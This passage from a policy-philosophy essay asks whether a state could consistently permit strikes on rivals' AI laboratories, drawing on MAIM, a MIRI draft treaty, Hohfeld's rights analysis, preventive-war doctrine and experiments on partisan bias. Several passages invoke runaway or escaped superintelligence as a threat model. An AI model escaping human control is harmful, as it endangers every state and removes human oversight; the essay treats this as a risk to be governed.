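The US government might also object that OpenAI is a private company and that its accidents are not acts of the American state. Rivals may ignore this distinction. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. The analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rule permitting strikes would have to cover private projects anyway, since private companies train most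 of the models that worry its advocates.

### How advocates and critics treat the reversed case

Soon after the MAIM paper appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at the American policy institute RAND, criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their complaint that threatening to sabotage a rival's project is "unilateral and coercive", and reply that it confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the state that pursues total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power.

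They apply this argument to other states as well as the United States, which makes them more consistent than most writers on the subject. They write that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They think that even the allies of a state that began an intelligence recursion would be right to worry, because those allies would also suffer if the state lost control. They want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other".

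A government whose own laboratories were the target would find Hendrycks and Khoja's reply harder to accept. They call the target an aggressor because it is making a bid for dominance, but they expect strikes because no state can trust a rival that alone has superintelligence, whatever the rival intends. If Russia wrecked the data centre of an American company that wanted only to sell software and cure diseases, Washington would, on their argument, have to agree that Russia was defending itself. Patell and Guest criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for never considering whether a state could earn some of that trust.

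Delaney examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power. He adds that the gap between the two countries matters more than when either crosses some threshold, so China would have less to fear if it stayed close behind. A Chinese official who accepted Delaney's premise could justify striking an American laboratory in the same words that an American official would use about a Chinese one.

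In the CNAS report, Stokes analyses both countries' choices and divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. But his nine recommendations are all for Washington, and none is about protecting American data centres from a Chinese government that had held its own exercise on when to intervene.

Wilkins takes the "laggard state" in Stokes's passage on sabotage to be the United States, but the term currently fits China better. The research institute Epoch AI puts American frontier models some months ahead, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), the Chinese-language news site 华侨网's article on the report. With China as the laggard, Stokes's passage describes the reversed case, in which Chinese agents or hackers sabotage an American laboratory.

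Critics in the Chinese-language press mostly objected to the threat against China, but in terms that would also protect the United States. Global Times's warning about the "strategic threat" label covered any country's facilities, not only China's. If Beijing adopted that principle, it could not strike American data centres even when it feared what was being trained there. 华侨网 likewise argued that technological competition is no reason to declare war. Neither considered a project that really was about to escape human control, the case that advocates of strikes care about most.

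A TechRadar writer asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres to preserve itself, if the United States may strike because it does not trust China with AGI. The writer meant this as an objection to strikes, but it works only against people who would answer no, and Hendrycks and Khoja are committed to something close to yes.

### A liberty to strike

A defender of the permission can answer yes to TechRadar's question without welcoming the strikes. The defence depends on a distinction the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew in 1913 between two things lawyers call rights. I have a *claim-right* if somebody owes me a duty, as a borrower owes a lender repayment. I have a *liberty* to do something if I have no duty not to do it, but a liberty does not oblige anybody to let me succeed.

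Hohfeld discusses the owners of a shrimp salad who tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise not to interfere. The guest wrongs nobody if he eats the salad, and an owner does not wrong him by holding the dish so tightly that he can't.

A strike permission can therefore take two forms:

*Liberty form: if condition C holds, x has no duty to y to refrain from striking y's project.*

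*Claim form: if condition C holds, x has no such duty, and y has a duty to x not to retaliate.*

A government that endorses only the liberty form can consistently say that China may attack a laboratory in Texas and that the United States may shoot down whatever China sends. Most espionage already works roughly like this. Governments send spies abroad and imprison foreign spies they catch at home, and few see any inconsistency in doing both.

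This is the best defence of the permission's consistency, and it shows that a government can endorse the rule without consenting to lose its laboratories. The government would still give up a lot by endorsing it. At present every state has a right to demand that other states refrain from force against its territory. Under the liberty form, a state would lose that right whenever condition C held. The target could not claim compensation. It also could not take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that international law allows only in response to another state's wrongful act. It could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cutting off trade that no treaty protected.

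The liberty form, which leaves the target free to fight back, is also hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's plea of self-defence. An American tribunal at Nuremberg held in the *Ministries* case of 1949 that "there can be no self-defense against self-defense". If a Russian attack on an American laboratory were lawful self-defence, the United States would have no legal right to fight it off and would lose the freedom that made the permission tolerable.

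The reason for striking creates a bigger difficulty. Hohfeld's guest *may* eat the salad, but people who fear human extinction usually claim that somebody *ought* to stop the project. If Washington says that states ought to destroy any AI project that is about to escape control, it must also say that China ought to destroy an American project in the same condition. Shooting down the Chinese missiles would then protect the very thing that Washington says must be stopped. The government could still defend the laboratory if it honestly believed that China was mistaken, or it could evacuate the people inside. But it couldn't consistently agree that the project is about to kill everyone and defend it because it is American.

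So the liberty defence works best when governments fear a rival's power. Two governments that each fear domination by the other can both accept that strikes are permitted and still resist them, much as rival firms can both try to win the same customer. The defence works worst when the fear is of a runaway AI, because the target then has the same reason as the attacker to want the strike to succeed.

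The freedom to resist is also worth more to some states than to others. A country with good air defences and skilled hackers might readily accept the liberty form because it expects to win. Hare's test would require its leaders to imagine governing a country with neither. The freedom to resist a cruise missile would be of little use to that country, just as the freedom to hold on to the dish is of little use to the salad owner when the guest is much stronger.

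MAIM's defenders would in practice restrict even a strong state's freedom. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a state keeps hardening its projects while refusing to negotiate or let others see what it is doing, its rivals will have ample proof of hostile intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". This advice is about how rivals are likely to react and doesn't oblige the target to stay exposed. Still, a target that can protect itself only by inviting a heavier attack has less freedom than the liberty form seemed to allow.

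Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, recommend nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, partly so that conflict would not disrupt American progress. The liberty form of the rule would leave a government free to follow their advice. If every AI power did so successfully, strikes would still be permitted but would achieve little.

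### A promise not to retaliate

Article XII of the MIRI draft treaty gives an attacker not only a liberty to strike but also, in Hohfeld's terms, a claim-right against retaliation. Under paragraph 8, parties may not treat another party's "measured" protective action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action that meets the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a "justification for the use of force".

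The clause plainly forbids retaliation after the attack. It is less clear whether it also forbids shooting down incoming missiles, because an interception uses force but isn't a reprisal. If it does, a party would have to stand by while others destroyed its data centre. If it doesn't, the two countries' forces could fight over the data centre without either government breaking the treaty.

Suppose a Chinese strike destroys a data centre in Texas where a company has secretly exceeded the compute limit. China should normally have tried milder measures first, so Washington would have had warnings and a chance to close the site. A government that can keep its companies within the limit might accept these terms because it could expect to avoid strikes by doing so, just as honest people accept that thieves should go to prison because they can avoid prison by not stealing.

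The comparison fails if the alarm was false. China needs only "credible evidence" of forbidden activity, and credible evidence can be wrong. A forged document or a misread pattern of electricity use might persuade a careful analyst that an ordinary data centre was training a forbidden model. If the attack was otherwise necessary and proportionate given what China knew, the United States could have obeyed every rule, lost the building and the people in it, and still be obliged not to impose sanctions on China. If the Executive Council's review found the action unnecessary or badly targeted, it could lead to measures under another article, but Article XII does not promise the victim compensation.

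That is much more than the liberty form demands. A compliant government would be accepting attacks it could do nothing to avoid. Under Scanlon's theory, the people inside the building could reasonably reject such terms if a workable alternative required better evidence. Drafters could weaken the objection by requiring proof of an actual breach or by making the attacker liable for its mistakes. Either change would make a timely strike harder to justify, because the evidence would usually be incomplete.

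Even a government that sincerely accepted paragraph 8 might not keep to it. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem with American promises to use powerful AI with restraint, in which leaders are replaced or change their minds. A promise to tolerate a strike has the same weakness. The president who signed the treaty may have left office before a strike happens, and the successor would have to explain to angry voters why the United States is not allowed even to sanction the country responsible.

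Because paragraph 8 covers only "measured" attacks, that successor could call the attack excessive, claim that the paragraph did not apply, and retaliate before the Council had finished its review. An attacker therefore could not rely on the clause when it would matter most.

### The positions a government could hold

A government can avoid this problem by rejecting the permission, but it must then give up its own strikes too. Global Times comes closest to stating this position in general terms, although it is a newspaper and cannot bind Beijing. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, come closer to a policy that would fit it. They do not suggest bombing anything, though they do not say that strikes are wrong. If a dangerous AI came from abroad, they would have the United States cut it off from American networks and computers, coordinate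 emergency plans with allies, and use a crisis channel to Beijing.

Isolation might contain a system that spreads over the internet, but it would do little about a rival that used AI to design better missile defences. Wasinger and Yang concede that no national firewall would be enough on its own. A government that rejects strikes has to accept that some foreign projects it believes are dangerous will continue.

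The permission is easier to accept for a government that stops its own dangerous projects. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues comes closest to this, because it binds both the United States and China, and they openly list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. Each government could check the other's compliance for itself. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They therefore don't ask the United States to halt alone, which would be consistent in principle but would quickly shrink its lead.

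Halting its AI projects protects a government from strikes only if the condition for strikes is something it can control, such as a compute limit. Under the open version of the rule, it might halt every project and still lose a data centre to a rival that wrongly suspected it of running a secret laboratory.

Some governments might prefer to make their projects less frightening without stopping them. Patell and Guest suggest that Washington could publicly promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, write respect for their sovereignty into its AI systems' rules, and change who in the government may use the most powerful systems. They admit such promises would be hard to believe if the United States was certain to gain overwhelming power, because it would be enormously tempted to break them. They think rivals will probably be less certain than that, so modest reassurance could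 be enough to prevent a war. Reassurance would lower the chance of a strike on American laboratories, but Washington would still have to decide whether such a strike would wrong the United States.

The remaining option is for a government to keep its projects and accept strikes on them. Hare's fanatic would gladly do this to prevent runaway AI. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the policy closest to this, since they want every major power's projects to remain open to attack, including those in the country where they work. They are not fanatics in Hare's sense, because they think mutual vulnerability serves each state's interests and hope the threat will make most attacks unnecessary.

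A government that accepted strikes in advance would mostly be agreeing to let foreigners overrule its judgement when it is surest that they are wrong. If Washington agreed that an American AI was out of control, it would not need China to bomb the data centre. Wasinger and Yang want the government to have the legal power and the equipment to shut such a site down itself, including the backup generators that would keep it running without grid power. A foreign strike would be needed only if the government could not stop the project or did not believe that it had to.

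If Stokes's recommendations were Washington's complete policy, Washington would not yet hold any of these positions. The United States would continue its own work on AGI and prepare for the possibility of stopping China's, without having decided whether China could do the same in return. If Washington decided that China could not, it would need to name a difference between the two countries that justified the decision.

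## Can the rule be written so that it exempts one's own side?

A government that wants to strike foreign laboratories without accepting strikes on its own has to show that the two cases differ. To exempt its own laboratories from attack, it would have to explain why they are less dangerous than other countries'. If it instead claimed a right to strike that it denied to other states, it would have to explain why it is a better judge or enforcer than they are.

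### Relevant differences and disguised names

A difference must meet three conditions to justify an exemption. The state must be able to describe it without proper names. It must be relevant to the danger, or to how well a state can judge and remove the danger. And the state must be willing to accept strikes on its own projects if it loses that difference, and to spare a rival that gains it.

A drafter can single out a country without naming it by using a description that only that country fits. "Any federal republic with fifty states," for example, means the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 similarly defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Exactly five countries fit that definition, and since the date had passed before anyone signed, no other country could qualify. India exploded a device in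 1974, so it is not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

A rule that applies to only one country may still be fair. If only one laboratory were training a model able to design a plague, a rule against such training would affect only that laboratory, and its government would have little reason to call the rule biased. Other states would have more reason to suspect bias if a government raised its proposed compute limit every time one of its own companies approached it.

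### Democratic government

Democracies might argue that an elected government deserves more trust with powerful AI because voters, courts and newspapers can punish it for abuses. An autocrat with superintelligence might never lose power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A rule that exempts democracies does not covertly name particular states, and many people share the intuition behind it. In surveys, Americans and Britons have been more willing to support bombing an autocracy's nuclear sites than a democracy's.

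A Chinese official could reply that American voters mostly hold a president to account for what he does to Americans, and that foreigners have no vote. The official could add that the United States has fought several wars abroad since 1979, when China fought its last major one, against Vietnam. Beijing also calls its own system a democracy, but the system fails any ordinary definition of one because the ruling party forbids rivals to compete for power. The point about foreigners is stronger. A government that treats its own citizens well may still treat foreigners badly, and foreigners would have to accept the exemption.

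The argument from democracy also covers only misuse. A government's character affects how it uses an AI system it controls, but not what the system does once nobody controls it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that an escaped superintelligence might end up ruling states. The winner of the race would then be in the same position as the loser. So a democracy cannot claim immunity for a laboratory that is about to lose control of its AI system.

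The form of government might still affect how likely such an accident is. A free press can expose unsafe practices early, whereas the Soviet government kept silent about the Chernobyl disaster for more than two days. But then the relevant difference is openness about accidents, and the rule should use that as its criterion instead of the form of government. It would then protect an open company in an autocracy but not a secretive one in California.

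To honour the exemption consistently, Washington would also have to spare a dangerous-looking Indian or Brazilian project and agree that American laboratories would become fair targets if a president cancelled an election. A government that accepted all this could reasonably count democracy as evidence against misuse, but not as a guarantee against it.

### Rogue states

A narrower distinction is based on what a state has done, whatever its form of government. David Luban, a professor of law and philosophy at Georgetown University, proposed one in *Preventive War* (2004), written the year after the American invasion of Iraq. He rejects a general doctrine under which any state may attack when fighting now looks better than fighting later, mainly because it would permit too many wars. He accepts a doctrine restricted to attacks on rogue states, meaning states with militaristic policies, an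 ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing capacity to threaten others.

Luban's model is Hitler's Germany. Hitler had praised aggression in *Mein Kampf*, his storm troopers fought in the streets, and he rearmed and sent soldiers into the Rhineland years before the Munich agreement, so Britain and France had good reason to disbelieve his promises of peace. Luban thinks that with such a state there is almost no difference between preventive and pre-emptive force, if "imminent" means nearly certain rather than soon.

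He does not want governments to reach near-certainty just by adding up the years. If a rival has a 10% chance of attacking each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack within *N* years is

1 − 0.9^*N*.

If a rival has a 10% chance of attacking each year, the cumulative chance of an attack passes 80% after a little more than 15 years. Yet such a rival probably has no plan to attack, so calling the attack imminent would make the word meaningless. A state could use the same arithmetic against almost any AI programme, since even a 5% yearly chance of disaster adds up to more than 80% in the thirty-second year. Luban wants the judgement to rest on the adversary's history, policies and intentions, and says that the mere chance of a tragic accident or a change of mind is not enough.

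Luban's doctrine allows only the threatened state to wage preventive war. He thought that Saddam Hussein's Iraq was a rogue state, but that it would probably have used any new weapons against Iran or perhaps Israel. If the Iraqi weapons programme had been real, Iran or Israel might have had grounds for a preventive war, but the United States and Britain still would not have.

Luban's criteria name no particular state and would apply to any, including his own. China would be hard to fit into them on its AI programme alone, though a hawk could also cite its military build-up and threats towards Taiwan. A Chinese hawk could respond by citing the Iraq war, since Luban himself concluded that American leaders had argued for it in bad faith.

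The doctrine fits misuse much better than loss of control. Luban requires the gravity of the threat to arise from the target state's intentions, and a government whose laboratory accidentally releases a dangerous AI did not intend the threat. If accidents did count, his rule that only potential victims may act would exclude few states, because a runaway superintelligence would threaten every state.

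But his own reasoning makes accidents hard to ignore. He writes that a doctrine without arbitrary elements would consider how likely and how destructive a harm is, and whether those responsible are willing or able to remove it, whatever its source. Poisons from a foreign factory can kill people just as terrorists can. He leaves accidents out to limit the number of wars. Someone who expects runaway AI to kill everyone could argue that this harm is bad enough to deserve an exception. That exception would depend on the condition of the AI system, so it would apply equally to a laboratory in Texas and one in Shenzhen.

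Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, replies to Luban with an exception that depends on how the enemy reacts. What he calls predatory terrorists want to kill their victims whatever the victims do, so announcing a plan to strike them first cannot make them more hostile. Most governments, by contrast, adjust their plans to what others threaten. An escaped AI might be as unresponsive to threats as Shue's terrorists, but the government of the country where it was trained would still react to a bombing.

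### A better safety record

A state whose laboratories really are safer can point to a much more relevant difference, because safeguards directly affect the chance of losing control. If American companies tested their models more thoroughly and contained them better than Chinese companies did, Washington could propose a rule that exempted every project meeting a stated safety standard.

Beijing could claim to be the more careful side. Rendall and colleagues argue that striving to reach AGI first encourages a race to the bottom on safety. They do not think China is bent on racing to superintelligence yet, while the Trump administration has promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. If haste causes accidents, the country in less of a hurry has some claim to be safer. American officials could answer that a laboratory can be both slow and careless, and that China may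 be moving more slowly only because it has fewer chips.

Better measurements would help settle the argument, but Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. A clean record is also mainly evidence about existing systems. A company that has safely trained ten weak models may still lose control of a much stronger one.

Even so, this difference can pass the whole test, though it doesn't exempt anyone's own side. The rule would protect a careful laboratory in Shanghai, and American companies would be safe under it only while they met the standard. Requiring every laboratory to obtain a certificate from an American agency would put a proper name back into the rule.

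### A lead held with good intentions

If someone is bound to build superintelligence, it seems better that a well-meaning state should build it first, and a state with a comfortable lead could slow down and be careful. Striking the leader might let someone worse get there first. Hendrycks and colleagues exempt no country's projects from sabotage, but they still want to keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront.

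But the rival can describe its intentions in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues think states compete for power more to protect themselves than to dominate. If so, Washington and Beijing may both be sincere when they say they only want security. Neither has much reason to believe the other, particularly after Donald Trump's declaration, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

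A lead in AI also increases the fear of domination that advocates cite to justify strikes. The leader's good intentions would have to outweigh the extra power its lead gives it, and those intentions can change faster than its power.

Intentions can still count against a state. Aggressive intentions tend to leave public evidence, such as threats and earlier invasions, whereas peaceful declarations are easy to make, and Hitler made many. A state shows peaceful intentions more convincingly when it gives something up, for example by accepting the legal limits on the use of AI that Patell and Guest suggest, but any other country could do the same.

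The exemption also fails if another country takes the lead. A rule that protected a well-meaning leader would protect China if China drew ahead and made credible promises. Stokes, however, wants Washington to study how it might keep China from reaching AGI. If the United States would drop the rule after falling behind, the exemption for "the leader" was only ever an exemption for the United States.

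### The guarantor of world order

The last candidate concerns who may strike. Somebody has to enforce a rule against dangerous projects, and most states lack the means. If one state has the intelligence services and weapons to do so, and already protects trade and weaker allies, perhaps it should have special powers, as a sheriff does.

Luban considers such an exemption for the United States, which would let Washington fight preventive wars under the general doctrine while every other state kept to the restricted one. The argument for it rests on more than American strength, since it claims that only American power can uphold an order that includes market economies and human rights. Luban takes the double standard seriously but concludes that its supporters have not given good enough reasons to abandon the restricted doctrine as a rule for all states.

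A sheriff's authority comes from a law that also binds the sheriff. A state that appoints itself has no such law behind it, and China could claim to guarantee a different order, perhaps one that values non-interference more than elections. Washington would have to say whether the privilege of striking would pass to China if China became the strongest power. If it would, American laboratories would then be open to Chinese strikes. If it would not, the privilege was never based on the ability to keep order.

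In August 2002, Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, endorsed regime change in Iraq in his syndicated column and admitted that justified pre-emption "runs counter to modern international law", as Grandin (2015) recounts. But he warned against making pre-emption a universal principle available to every nation, which, as Luban reports, would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other. He also thought that the most powerful country had a special obligation to justify its actions by principles that went beyond its own power. A principle that applied only to the United States could not have met that obligation.

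In *The Rules on Preventive Force*, Kissinger set a limit that names no country. He wrote that preventive force is not an issue in relations with an established major nuclear adversary, because threatening to strike first might tempt a power with vulnerable weapons to strike even earlier. The United States had held back from attacking both the Soviet Union and China as they built up their arsenals. Applied to AI, this limit would rule out strikes between the United States and China, the two countries that advocates of strikes worry about most. It would leave countries without nuclear weapons exposed, even though nuclear weapons only make a country's AI laboratories more dangerous to attack, not less likely to lose control of their models.

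The International Court of Justice considered a powerful state's claim to a special right of this kind in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission to secure the mines as evidence. The Court held Albania responsible for the deaths, but it rejected Britain's claimed right to intervene and found unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. It said that such a right had led to serious abuses in the past and would by its nature be reserved for the most powerful states.

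The Court ruled against Britain's search for the mines even though Britain had a real grievance and was right that they were there. Its objection also applies to rules that give every state the same permission on paper. Albania could not have sent a fleet to search Portsmouth harbour, and few countries could bomb a guarded data centre in Virginia. Many ordinary rights benefit some states more than others, as the freedom of the seas benefits those with ships, but a right to attack also makes weak states less safe. Cyber sabotage weakens the objection somewhat, because a poor country such as North Korea can train good hackers without a modern air force.

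After the Bush administration announced its doctrine of pre-emption in 2002, Rice, O'Hanlon and Steinberg warned in a Brookings policy brief that other countries resented Washington for claiming a right it denied them. They feared these countries would become less willing to help against terrorism. O'Connell (2025), who believes that states have no power to abolish the ban on force, argues that the United States and its democratic allies have promoted a two-tier order in which they may use force with little legal support, and that the Global South sees this as a double standard. Such resentment would make it harder for Washington to persuade other countries to share intelligence on secret AI projects.

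### Whether consent makes the difference

Defenders of unequal rights can point out that international law already includes such rights. The UN Charter names the five states that hold a veto in the Security Council. The NPT lets the same five keep nuclear weapons while the other parties promise never to acquire any. Most governments accept both treaties, so naming particular states cannot by itself make a rule unacceptable.

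A rule can exempt one's own side without being inconsistent if the states it disadvantages have agreed to it. A loan contract names a particular lender and borrower, but it is consistent because it rests on a principle that applies to everyone, that people should keep the agreements they freely make. An unequal treaty can rest on the same principle. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they got benefits including access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to negotiate disarmament. They can leave on three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the treaty does not bind them.

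Many smaller states disliked the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, but the great powers made clear that there would be no United Nations without it. Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a draft of the Charter to show what a vote against the veto would mean. The smaller states still had a choice, and most preferred an unequal organisation to none. International law treats a treaty as void if one side obtained it by threatening force, but it tolerates a good deal of hard bargaining.

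Neither treaty grants anything close to an unequal right to strike. In practice, the veto shields a permanent member from punishment, but Article 2(4) binds that member like any other state. The NPT gives the five no right to bomb the reactors of states that break their promises. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee is a better precedent. In it, newly independent Cyprus agreed that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take action to restore the island's constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, and its troops are still there. Cyprus has argued that it had to accept the treaty to gain independence, and that the treaty could not authorise an invasion in any case.

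The Cypriot example suggests that before a government agrees to an unequal right to strike AI projects, it should ask whether it could refuse, what it would get in return, who would decide that the conditions had been met, and how it could make the attacker leave. China would have no reason to grant the United States a right to strike Chinese laboratories without getting the same right in return. A bargain between the two against everyone else is easier to imagine. Smaller countries might give up frontier projects, and accept strikes if they cheated, in exchange for access to AI services and inspections of American and Chinese laboratories. Article 2(4) would still protect any country that refused the bargain.

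## How fairly would states judge rivals' projects and their own?

Somebody must decide when a rule applies, even if it names no country and exempts nobody. Under the open version of the strike permission, each state judges whether its rivals' projects are dangerous. The criterion version replaces that judgment with a stated limit, but a rival may still decide whether a project has passed it. John Locke saw a similar problem in letting everyone punish wrongs done to them, writing in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that "self-love will make men partial to themselves and their friends". He proposed that people set up governments to judge between them, but noted that the rulers of independent states had no such judge above them.

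Researchers have since measured this partiality in lawsuits, and political scientists have studied how people and governments choose which nuclear programmes to attack. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI projects, so any conclusion about them must rest on analogy.

### A lawsuit seen from both sides

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of people argue a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the design. Both members of each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had too. They guessed how much a judge had awarded on the same evidence, with a bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral outsider would consider fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes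 without agreement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they didn't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Some participants learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their estimates. The pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often, though the order should make no difference if people merely bargain hard for whichever side they are on. Once the researchers allowed for the gap between the two sides' estimates, the order no longer seemed to matter, which suggests that people who knew their roles had read the evidence differently. Intelligence analysts are always in the first group's position, because they know which country they work for before they open a file.

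In a later experiment, reported in *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same case to 98 business students, whose course grades depended on how well they bargained. Under the ordinary conditions, plaintiffs expected the judge to award an average of $21,783 more than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Across the whole experiment, this gap in expectations averaged $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that didn't.

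The direction of this bias is better established than its size, which may be smaller than these figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). Learning the role first again reduced settlements, but by much less. Their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect, although they still considered the replication a success.

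Professionals misjudge their cases too. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, cite a study of 2,000 California civil trials in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants turned down an offer better than the result they got in court. The defendants' mistakes were rarer but cost $1.14 million on average, against $43,100 for the plaintiffs'. Lawyers with more years in practice did no better. Spamann (2024) repeats the caution that lawyers in real cases choose which side to work for, so their optimism may partly reflect that choice. Random assignment to sides in the experiments rules out this explanation.

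A government applying a strike permission would also have to compare a rival's conduct with that of its own companies. In a 1954 study that Babcock and colleagues describe, Hastorf and Cantril had students from Princeton and Dartmouth watch a rough football game between their universities and count the fouls. Students at each university counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did. Two governments could likewise look at the same list of laboratory accidents and disagree about which country had the worse record.

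### Attempts to remove the bias

Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. Babcock and colleagues report earlier work in which participants who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Paying people for accuracy does not seem to help either. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Glöckner and Engel (2010) had people play a prosecutor or defence counsel and then predict the court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured the side they had played, even though they had left the role and could earn a substantial sum for being right. Engel and Glöckner (2014), a later version of the paper, describes a study in which people investigated a university cheating case for either the university or the student. These investigators, whose job most resembles an intelligence analyst's, were also biased despite instructions to be fair.

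Making people argue against themselves did help. Babcock and colleagues asked half of their business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. In that group, the average gap between the two sides' predictions fell to $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. A defence ministry could copy this by requiring a written case that a suspect foreign laboratory is harmless before anyone proposes attacking it.

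Such a requirement might help less when a cabinet is deciding whether to strike. Stark and Milyavsky tried a similar prompt on 468 law students from twelve American law schools. It reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would do, but not in their views of what settlement would be fair. They also cite a study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which the prompt did not work. The researchers who ran that study suggested that people resist correction more when they have more at stake. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, also finds that the bias generally persists despite experience and attempts to correct it. A decision to strike involves both a prediction about what an AI system will do and a judgement about how much risk one country may impose on another, and the prompt seems to help mainly with predictions.

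Suspicion can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, in which students interrogated suspects about a mock theft. The researchers told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. People who listened to recordings thought the suspects in the 80% group sounded more defensive. They judged 40% of that group guilty, compared with 30% of the other, although that difference could plausibly be due to chance. Similarly, if foreign spies keep probing an AI laboratory, its managers could tighten security, and the spies' government may take the new secrecy as a sign that the laboratory has something to hide.

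Governments could be better or worse judges than the participants in these experiments. Governments have months to work and can set teams of analysts against one another, but they seldom find out whether they were right, especially if they have destroyed the project. Their interests can also bias them in either direction. A government that dreads retaliation has a motive to believe that a rival's project is harmless, so it might ignore a real danger. The experiments give good reason to expect partiality, but they don't show whether a particular government would be too alarmed or too complacent.

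### How states have chosen nuclear targets

In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked samples of Americans and Britons whether they would support a military strike on a country that was building nuclear weapons. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, along with details such as its alliances and trade. Support was substantially lower for striking a democracy than for striking an otherwise identical autocracy, mainly because respondents considered a democracy less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack one. Expectations about the cost of a strike or its chances of success mattered much less.

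For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. States were more likely to do either when they had fought a violent conflict with the target, when their foreign policy interests diverged from the target's, or when the target was highly autocratic. The United States, for example, considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, but historians have found no comparable American plan to stop France, which tested a bomb in 1960.

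All three factors concern the target's politics or its relations with the attacker, not its progress towards a bomb. Governments may still have been responding to danger rather than dislike, because a bomb is more dangerous in hostile hands, and Washington had sensible reasons to worry less about a French one. Past conflict may have given officials good evidence of what the other side would do, or it may have made them exaggerate the threat, and a statistical association cannot separate these explanations. The survey does slightly better because respondents read identical descriptions of the weapons programme, but they could still reasonably infer that an autocracy was more likely to use the bomb. The moral objection to attacking a democracy, however, affected support for a strike without making the bomb any less dangerous.

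A rival's hostility is a better guide to the risk that it will misuse AI than to the risk that its developers will lose control of a system. If governments chose AI targets as they have chosen nuclear ones, they might use a rule meant to prevent loss of control to bomb an enemy's fairly careful laboratory while leaving an ally's reckless one alone.

The nuclear studies cannot show that governments would behave this way. Attacks on nuclear sites are rare, and a few bitter rivalries account for many of them. Survey respondents were only imagining a decision that leaders would make with secret intelligence and real forces. Nuclear weapons also cannot make decisions, so neither study could test what happens when a government fears a foreign machine more than it fears the machine's owners. That fear might lead hostile governments to warn each other and cooperate, since both would suffer if the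 machine escaped.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

Even biased governments find some nuclear evidence hard to dispute. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how much of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Two hostile governments may therefore agree on how much enriched uranium a country has, even if they disagree about why it is enriching it.

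Even so, states can misjudge nuclear projects badly. In 2002 the US government claimed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enrichment centrifuges. It chose this more alarming interpretation over that of experts at its own Department of Energy, who correctly thought the tubes were for conventional rockets.

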